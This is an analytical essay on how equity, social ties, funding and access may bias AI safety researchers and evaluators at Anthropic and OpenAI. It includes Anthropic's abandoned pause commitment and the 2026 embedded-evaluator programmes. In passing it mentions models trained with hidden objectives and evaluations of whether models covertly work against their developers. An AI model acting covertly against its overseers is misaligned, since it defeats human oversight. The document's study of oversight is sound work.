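Owning shares can also make people more careful, since a serious accident or scandal could wipe out much of their savings. But it gives them no extra reason to avoid everyone being killed. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if Anthropic caused this, its shares would perform no differently from its bonds.

Many of the owners intend to give much of the money away. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, though the pledges aren't legally binding, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Mowshowitz notes that employees receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. These commitments weaken the selfish motive but may leave the bias in place. A researcher who plans to spend the money on malaria nets still has a reason, and one that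 feels much better than greed, to want a high share price.

### Working among people who agree

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role for about eight months from October 2022, before there was much money to be made. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* summarises his memoir of the period. After the company served all-you-can-eat sushi one evening, a co-founder complained to staff that they weren't there to get rich and should be eating rice and beans. When Vendrov resigned, a friend was impressed that he hadn't waited for his first equity to vest, but Vendrov had never thought about it.

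Within weeks, Vendrov doubted that building customer-support tools served the company's mission, and he wasn't sure that its approach to alignment would work on stronger systems. He could not win a single argument about this with his colleagues, and concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He reconstructed much of this account from memory and warns against treating it as a description of the whole company. He also remembers leaders who could take criticism.

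This could change a person's mind because colleagues who have defended the company's strategy for years will have an answer to most of a newcomer's objections. Losing the argument feels like evidence of being wrong, and sometimes it is. But nobody at the company has spent as long improving the objections, so the newcomer hears the best case for the strategy and only a half-formed worry about it. Mrinank Sharma, who had much more standing than Vendrov, described a similar pull when he left in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him saying that the staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and he said that he had seen the difficulty in himself.

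A forum member named Jason, replying to Elmore, suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence other people more than other people influence them, which can't be true of everyone. This doesn't mean that safety researchers are usually wrong to think so, and a respected scientist may well be right. But that becomes less likely as the company grows. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of the people working there in September 2026 had joined less than two years earlier. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded, while a company spokesperson said that it remained true to its vision.

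Social pressure extends beyond the workplace, since someone in effective altruism circles who calls Anthropic reckless may be talking about a friend's employer. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

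### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can stop people from voicing criticism even if it doesn't change their judgement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, under the headline *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

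This went against what most employees understand by vesting, which is that they have already earned the shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left that spring because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, risking equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any of the company's documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents signed by Altman that allowed it to cancel equity. She also reported that OpenAI had pressed some departing employees to sign within seven days, and that it could exclude former employees from sales where they could cash in their equity.

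Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its exit papers. They still had to protect confidential information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that his company had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it and to raise safety concerns.

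Some former OpenAI staff had signed agreements giving up the right to complain about the company, so an outsider who noticed few complaints before May 2024 might have taken this as a good sign. Even with those agreements ended, people who hope for a job at one of these companies have reason to keep quiet. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who disputed much of Elmore's post, agreed that this could happen, but thought it was a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy than for those who deal with the companies.

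### Who joins and who leaves

A safety team can look captured by its employer even if none of its members has changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers could get a job at a frontier developer, and half of them think the company does more harm than good. If one in ten of these sceptics takes the job, along with six in ten of the others, the company has 50 sceptics and 300 others. If half the sceptics and a tenth of the others then leave within a year, 25 sceptics and 270 others remain. Sceptics now make up about 8% of the team, compared with 50% of the original 1,000 researchers.

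The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, but those who thought nobody should build such systems presumably didn't apply. A survey showing that safety staff trust their employer would therefore be weak evidence that working there had changed their views. Selection still matters because it determines who takes part in the company's decisions, and because new recruits who have doubts will find fewer allies.

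In a forum discussion in early 2025, Elmore predicted that, "generously", one in ten of the safety researchers who went to work at AI companies would remain an effective agent of the safety cause. The estimate came from her earlier work on wild animal welfare. She had considered whether advocates should get sympathetic people into American agencies such as the Fish and Wildlife Service, where they might one day influence a decision. After doing some interviews and looking at historical cases, she decided it was a bad idea. She gave no count of how many people in the agencies or at AI companies had kept or lost their convictions.

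Another participant said that, of the effective altruists who took highly paid finance jobs in order to donate, significantly more than 10% seemed to have kept their values. This person had no data either, so neither comparison can support a numerical estimate. The participant also conceded that a bank's aims are merely unrelated to altruism, while an AI company's plans might be opposed to it.

### Experiments on conflicts of interest

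Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how a personal stake affects judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the papers from a case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each predicted what a judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle.

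| When students learned which side they were on | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the papers | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the papers | $6,936 | 6% |

Both groups had the same evidence and the same bonus for accuracy, so most of the bias seems to have arisen while the students were reading, when they gave more weight to whatever helped their own side.

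Professional training may not prevent this. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a test of 139 auditors at one of the big American accounting firms. The auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company under audit had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for someone outside it.

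Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, compared what participants said publicly on behalf of a client with what they estimated privately, when they were paid only for accuracy. The private estimates also leaned towards the client, so participants apparently believed their slanted judgements and weren't simply saying what suited the client. This is the best experimental support for Elmore's claim that people don't notice their judgement changing, and it suggests that a researcher's sincerity is poor evidence of their independence.

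Other results are more encouraging. In Ronald King's *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002), people playing auditors developed the expected bias, but it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to follow group norms. Colleagues can apparently protect a person's judgement as well as distort it. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997), 4% of pairs failed to settle when students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, compared with 35% of pairs who had not done so.

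A researcher with a job offer should probably judge the company before joining it, and write the judgement down. Jason made a similar suggestion in his reply to Elmore, wondering whether recruits could announce in advance what would make them leave, live far below their salary so that they could afford to go, and keep enough friends outside the company. Nobody has tested whether this works for AI researchers, but it fits the finding that people judge more fairly before they know which side they are on.

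These experiments are only analogies. The participants spent a short time on a stranger's lawsuit or accounts, with little at stake. AI safety staff may spend years at a company and stand to gain millions, which could make the bias much stronger. But they also believe that their own lives depend on getting the answer right, and many of them know the research on bias well. The effects in the experiments were also moderate. A biased student misjudged an award by some thousands of dollars, which is far less serious than the complete loss of independence that Elmore describes.

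### Ethics staff and AI safety staff

Studies of people who work on ethics at technology companies come closer to the situation of safety researchers at AI companies, though they have no control groups and rely largely on interviews. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees whose job is to make a company's products more ethical. They found that these employees had to work within the industry's assumptions that talented engineers can be trusted to sort out problems, that ethical problems have technical solutions, and that their proposals must suit the market. An ethics owner can do useful work within these assumptions, but may stop asking whether the company should build the product at all.

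Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that people working on AI ethics in companies had kept their convictions but lacked power. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and had little to show managers who wanted measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising an ethical problem was personally risky. This fits Elmore's doubts about insiders' influence better than her claim about corruption, since people whose judgement had been corrupted wouldn't take such risks.

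Neither study was about staff who work on catastrophic risk. The evidence about those staff is mostly testimony, such as the recollections of Vendrov and Sharma, or Shaya Zarkesh's account of recognising motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic. All three resigned, so their experience may not be typical. Someone who had slowly and comfortably come round to the company's view would have no reason to write an essay about it. A much better test would be to ask researchers what they think of a company before it makes them an offer, and again two years later. It would have to include people who turned the offer down and people who left.

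### Joining anyway

Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In a post announcing the move, he wrote that AI had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future and that no AI company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her. The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's "anguished reasoning", but noted that the job would presumably make him a lot of money.

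Carlsmith based his case on what he expected the work to achieve. He was going to help design Claude's character, the values and dispositions that Anthropic tries to give its model. If a company is going to build powerful systems anyway, somebody will decide what values those systems should have, and he thought he could help improve that decision. He could believe this and still think that a wiser world would not let any company race ahead in this way.

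He seems aware of the danger here, but he wrote this before he had worked at Anthropic, so it shows what he believed at the start. If his opinion of the company later changes, the test is whether he would have accepted the reasons in 2025. He did at least publish his views, so other people can check.

Some employees also criticise their companies while still working for them. In October 2025, after OpenAI had sent legal demands to nonprofits that had campaigned against it, its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that this did not look good and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. One example can't show that such criticism is common, and his remark suggests that it can be risky.

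Warnings about AI in general are weaker evidence of independence. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is alarming, but it doesn't contradict his employer, Anthropic, whose share prospectus, Nolan reports, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pay and colleagues put the most pressure on a narrower belief, that the researcher's own company should be building these systems. A researcher could become completely unable to question that belief and still be very frightened of AI.

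Cotton-Barratt's main objection to Elmore was that the people he knows don't fit her claim that corruption is inevitable. He wanted prospective recruits to hear her comparison of company staff to a villain's henchmen, because it might help them notice something they would otherwise miss. But he thought she was wrong to present it as the truth about their situation. He added that working at a frontier developer can give people more expertise and a better platform for warning others.

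Outsiders have interests too. Elmore runs an organisation that exists to demand a pause, and she would risk her position and public reputation if she decided that company safety teams were doing more good than harm. A researcher at a nonprofit may depend on a donor with strong views, or have friends who would be appalled to see them defend Anthropic. These stakes are usually far smaller than a block of Anthropic shares. But the students in the lawsuit experiment stood to win only a few dollars, so a modest salary and a circle of like-minded friends may be enough to bias someone's judgement.

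One participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that an incentive to say something doesn't make it false. But the incentive is a reason for people with no opinion of their own not to rely on company staff, or on those who hope to join them, to judge whether company safety work helps. The participant thought that experts outside the companies were also divided on the question.

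## How company money and access can steer outside research

Many outside experts also depend on AI companies for grants, free computing or access to unreleased models, and some hope to work for one later. A company can shape a field without changing what any researcher believes, just by making some people's work easier than other people's.

Outside researchers depend more on companies as AI research moves out of universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a shift to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing power and engineers, which makes it hard for universities to reproduce or challenge the companies' work. Anyone who wants to know how a frontier model behaves during training has to ask its developer or study a smaller model instead.

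### What companies give to outside researchers

The simplest form of company support is a grant. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Anthropic's 2025 programme on AI and the economy was smaller. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company's own economists would award 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, so $2.5 million at most, along with free use of its products. Anthropic said it wanted researchers with a range of ideologies, but in both programmes the company helped to choose the subject.

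Companies also give away their products. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* values at $120,000. The gift is small compared with the cost of running the programme, but it means newcomers learn to do research with one company's tools.

Access can matter more than money. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' terms of service deter good-faith safety research, because researchers who provoke a model into harmful behaviour may lose their accounts or face legal action. Some companies run special access programmes for researchers, but the companies decide who gets in.

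Other outsiders sell services to the companies. Irregular, a security firm, tests and audits models for frontier developers. Three of its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which discloses that several of its recommendations match services Irregular sells.

The prospect of a job in industry can also steer research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A student who expects to join them has a reason to learn the methods that companies hire for. Independent groups have to compete with companies for staff. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, says METR has to pay for staff who might otherwise work at frontier companies, because it needs them to judge the companies' increasingly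 complex safety arguments.

### Donations from Anthropic's shareholders

The largest sums may come from people who own part of a company. If holders of Anthropic's staff stock options gave 1% of their $98.2 billion paper gain to AI safety, that would be $982 million. By comparison, the biggest recent grant to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, was $22.7 million. Much of this stock is still locked up, so any effect on the field is only a forecast.

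The Epoch grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose ties to Anthropic's founders are older than the company. In 2017 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. In its notice of the grant, the funder disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then both at OpenAI, were its advisers and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now his wife. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic.

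*Our funding* lists $34.6 million given to Epoch by Coefficient Giving since March 2025, about two-thirds of it in a single grant in October 2026. Nobody has shown that these ties altered any of Epoch's findings. But an organisation can refuse all company money and still rely on a donor who gains when a company does well.

### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described how company money could steer outside research in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Industrial selection is a shift in a research field caused by a company funding researchers whose honest methods already suit it. This can happen without bribery or altered results, as long as researchers differ in their methods and the field rewards those who produce the most.

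Holman and Bruner's historical example is a class of heart drugs. After a heart attack, patients with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so many cardiologists judged a drug by whether it suppressed those beats. Others thought the proper test was whether patients lived longer. Drug makers had good reason to fund the first group, whose studies were quicker and made the drugs look effective. In a large trial that finally counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two popular drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The cardiologists had reported honestly that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but suppressing them did not reliably predict longer survival.

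Holman and Bruner also built a mathematical model of a research community to show that the same thing can happen without any individual being corrupted. A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, half using method A and half using method B. A company funds those using A, so each can afford to train two successors, while each researcher using B can train only one. The successors use their teacher's method. Once the teachers retire, the field has 200 researchers using A and 100 using B.

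| Generation | Researchers using A | Researchers using B | Share using A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| First | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Second | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Third | 800 | 100 | 89% |

More generally, if method A starts with a share $s$ of the field and its users train $k$ times as many successors, its share after $n$ generations is

$$\frac{s\,k^n}{s\,k^n + (1 - s)}$$

A smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. If funded groups train only 20% more successors, their share reaches 63% after three generations and 86% after ten.

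By the third generation, nearly nine in ten experts favour method A. All of them may be sincere, and none need have taken company money personally. Testing individual researchers for bias, as in the experiments on auditors and law students, would not reveal this problem.

Independent grants may not fix the bias either. If a public funder steps in after the first generation and picks at random among equally good applicants, two-thirds of its money will go to users of method A. If it favors long publication lists, their share will be even higher, because company money paid for more experiments. Holman and Bruner concluded that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions.

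It isn't clear how well the idea of industrial selection applies to AI safety. A drug maker wants research to show that its drug works, whether or not it does. An AI company that pays for research on preventing a model from deceiving its users needs the method to work, because failures could hurt its customers and its reputation. On that question, the company and the public want much the same thing. Their interests diverge on whether a model is safe enough to release and whether the company should train the next one. Industrial selection would probably leave the field with plenty of good work on safety methods and fewer people asking whether models should be released or trained.

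### What happened in medicine and social media research

The best measurements of how company funding affects research come from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies, so if 50 of every 100 other studies reported such results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often.

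The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. We would expect this if companies influence research more through the choice of questions, comparisons and methods than through sloppy or fraudulent work. But those choices can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, which suggests that some researchers described their findings more favourably than the results justified.

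Social media research is closer to AI, because the companies control both the product and the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) used public records to trace earlier industry funding, collaboration and employment among researchers who had published in top journals. About half of the papers had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. The ties came mainly from a small group of scientists with lasting relationships with the companies. Papers with ties drew more attention from other academics, journalists and policymakers, and focused less on the effects of platform-wide features.

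That last finding looks a lot like industrial selection, but it has other possible explanations. Researchers already interested in individual users may have sought out the companies, for example, because only the companies had the data they needed. The study shows an association between ties and topics but can't show which came first.

### What is known about AI research

Studies of company influence on AI research have mostly counted financial ties or research topics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies, as had a majority of those who worked on AI ethics. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists, but didn't test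 whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

Two studies looked at what companies publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three subjects, and didn't expect commercial incentives to produce many more:

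- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- the safety of many AI systems interacting
- systems that are safe by design, as opposed to systems made safer after training.

The prediction about model organisms now looks wrong. In March 2025 an Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it, and the company has since used the method regularly. The other two gaps matter more after the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

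*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They gave less attention to problems that arise after release, including bias, misinformation, addictive features and errors in medicine or finance. Companies may keep some safety work secret for good reasons, so their publications are an imperfect guide to what they study. But outsiders can't build on research they never see, and they can't easily do the missing studies themselves without data on how people use the models.

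Academics' own preferences also affect what they study. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Most agreed that the field needed more of this research, but technical researchers valued it less than the others did, and lack of time, money and participants made it harder to do. About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, so a neglected topic doesn't prove that a company steered anyone away from it. Still, the survey shows that methods differ and resources are scarce, and company money can have a large effect in such a field.

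The clearest case of money buying privileged access is FrontierMath, a test made up of hard, unpublished math problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The following month, when OpenAI was already advertising its new model's score, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the arrangement earlier. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, but other companies had to compete on a test that their rival had paid for and largely seen.

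There is good evidence that companies fund and choose much of the research, but little evidence that this has changed AI safety researchers' conclusions. A direct test would compare what applicants went on to study after narrowly winning or losing a company grant.

### Refusing, pooling or disclosing the money

One remedy is to refuse company money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, according to *About METR*, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge.

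Even these rules leave some indirect ties. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. It would be very hard to find a rich person who cares a lot about AI safety and has no connection to the companies.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the level of risk. METR also noted, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't made public. Anthropic still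 gave METR closer access five months later, which counts against the idea that companies give access only to reviewers who praise them.

Publicly funded researchers do not have to please a paying client, but they still need access to companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models with their developers' consent. Public programmes can also receive company money. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute runs.

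A pooled fund puts some distance between a company and the choice of who receives its money, but how much depends on who runs the fund. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, run by an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute. When Meridian closed in 2025, the companies' own industry body took over the fund.

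Disclosure is easier and might have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath, but it doesn't remove bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high, and they exaggerated more when the other person knew this. The people they advised allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough.

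The research organisation RAND gave the independent reviewers of a paper by Gekker and colleagues a full list of the researchers' financial interests before they read it, and asked them to check whether its methods or recommendations favoured those interests. The paper cites research showing that such warnings make reviewers scrutinise work more closely. But in a randomised trial at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers who received authors' conflict-of-interest statements rated papers about the same as reviewers who didn't. Asking reviewers to check for bias, as RAND did, may work better than disclosure alone, though the trial didn't test that.

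### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both of their companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets.

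Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the company, so they cannot hold its shares or take its funding.

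Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by making first-phase agreements with four organisations. The terms below come from the companies' and evaluators' announcements and press reports.

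| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but has no veto |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can't use what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
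| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

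The OpenAI projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and that their access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI also has to approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.

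Critics think these terms break Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

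Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organisations and expects them to do valuable work, but thinks the programme falls short of the pledge. He says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good independently.

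The evaluators did win some useful rights. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR can say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Readers should at least be able to tell when a company has withheld something important, though they won't know what it was.

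Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But examiners placed inside banks have not always stayed independent. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. METR's six staff also lack the legal powers that the Fed, a public authority, had over banks, and the White House accord in which companies agreed to outside assessment is voluntary.

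The companies also choose their evaluators, so industrial selection could operate here even if they pay them nothing. An organisation that is given access will learn things its competitors can't, publish more interesting reports and attract better recruits. In a few years it may look like the best-qualified candidate for every new assessment. METR's record suggests that a critic can be chosen, but an organisation that opposes building such models at all has little chance of being invited.

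Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to reduce this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For about half of them, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

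A similar scheme for AI would have a public body assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy on the companies. It would probably work less well at first, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceiving its developers, whereas an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney a second time. Very few organisations can assess a frontier model, so random assignment would often pick the ones the companies have already chosen.

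## Why a company that fears AI may still race to build it

An outside evaluator can check how carefully a company works, but somebody still has to decide whether the company should be building such systems at all. People who take the risk of extinction seriously and carry on anyway usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whatever our company does.
2. Our company is more careful than its rivals.
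3. So the world is safer if our company is in front.
4. So anything that costs us the lead is bad for safety, even a precaution.

People who fear a technology can use this conclusion to argue for building it faster, though that doesn't quite follow. A company could believe it ought to lead and still use a month of its lead for testing, since a lead makes people safer only if some of it is used for safety. The argument also leaves out the company's effect on its rivals, who may speed up because they are competing with it. Altman's reasoning about Google in 2015 left out the same effect.

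Amodei rejects the argument that a company should hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wrote in November 2026 that this is not what the "race to the top" means. Shaya Zarkesh believes the argument shaped Anthropic's decisions anyway.

### Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic changed

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on models that operate computers, and he left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In his letter, he describes a gradual change of strategy. Anthropic began by doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, then settled on staying near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually people there came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable, not merely acceptable. He thinks altruism itself drove the change, because anyone who believes that Anthropic will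 do more good than its competitors has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how strong a case the company required before it would accept a decision that might make it fall behind.

Zarkesh wasn't there for Anthropic's early years, but the company's own documents support his account of them. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Anthropic began releasing Claude, which it did only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. By November 2026, Amodei was defending the advantages of being in front.

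The claim about recursive self-improvement is harder to confirm. Amodei's essays from autumn 2026 call for slower progress, but Zarkesh is describing what colleagues believed before then, and a chief executive's essays are poor evidence of what staff said to one another. Jacob Coxon, who resigned around the same time, gives a milder account. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that racing would force it to cut corners. He had worked there for four months, compared with nearly two years for Zarkesh.

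Zarkesh gives two examples of Anthropic abandoning safety policies because of competition. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with Claude, then reversed the decision. It also withdrew a commitment to pause, which matters much more.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic accepted that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

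Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This comes close to the must-lead argument, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

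Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states.

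In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI describe another problem with the old rules. A company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has crossed it.

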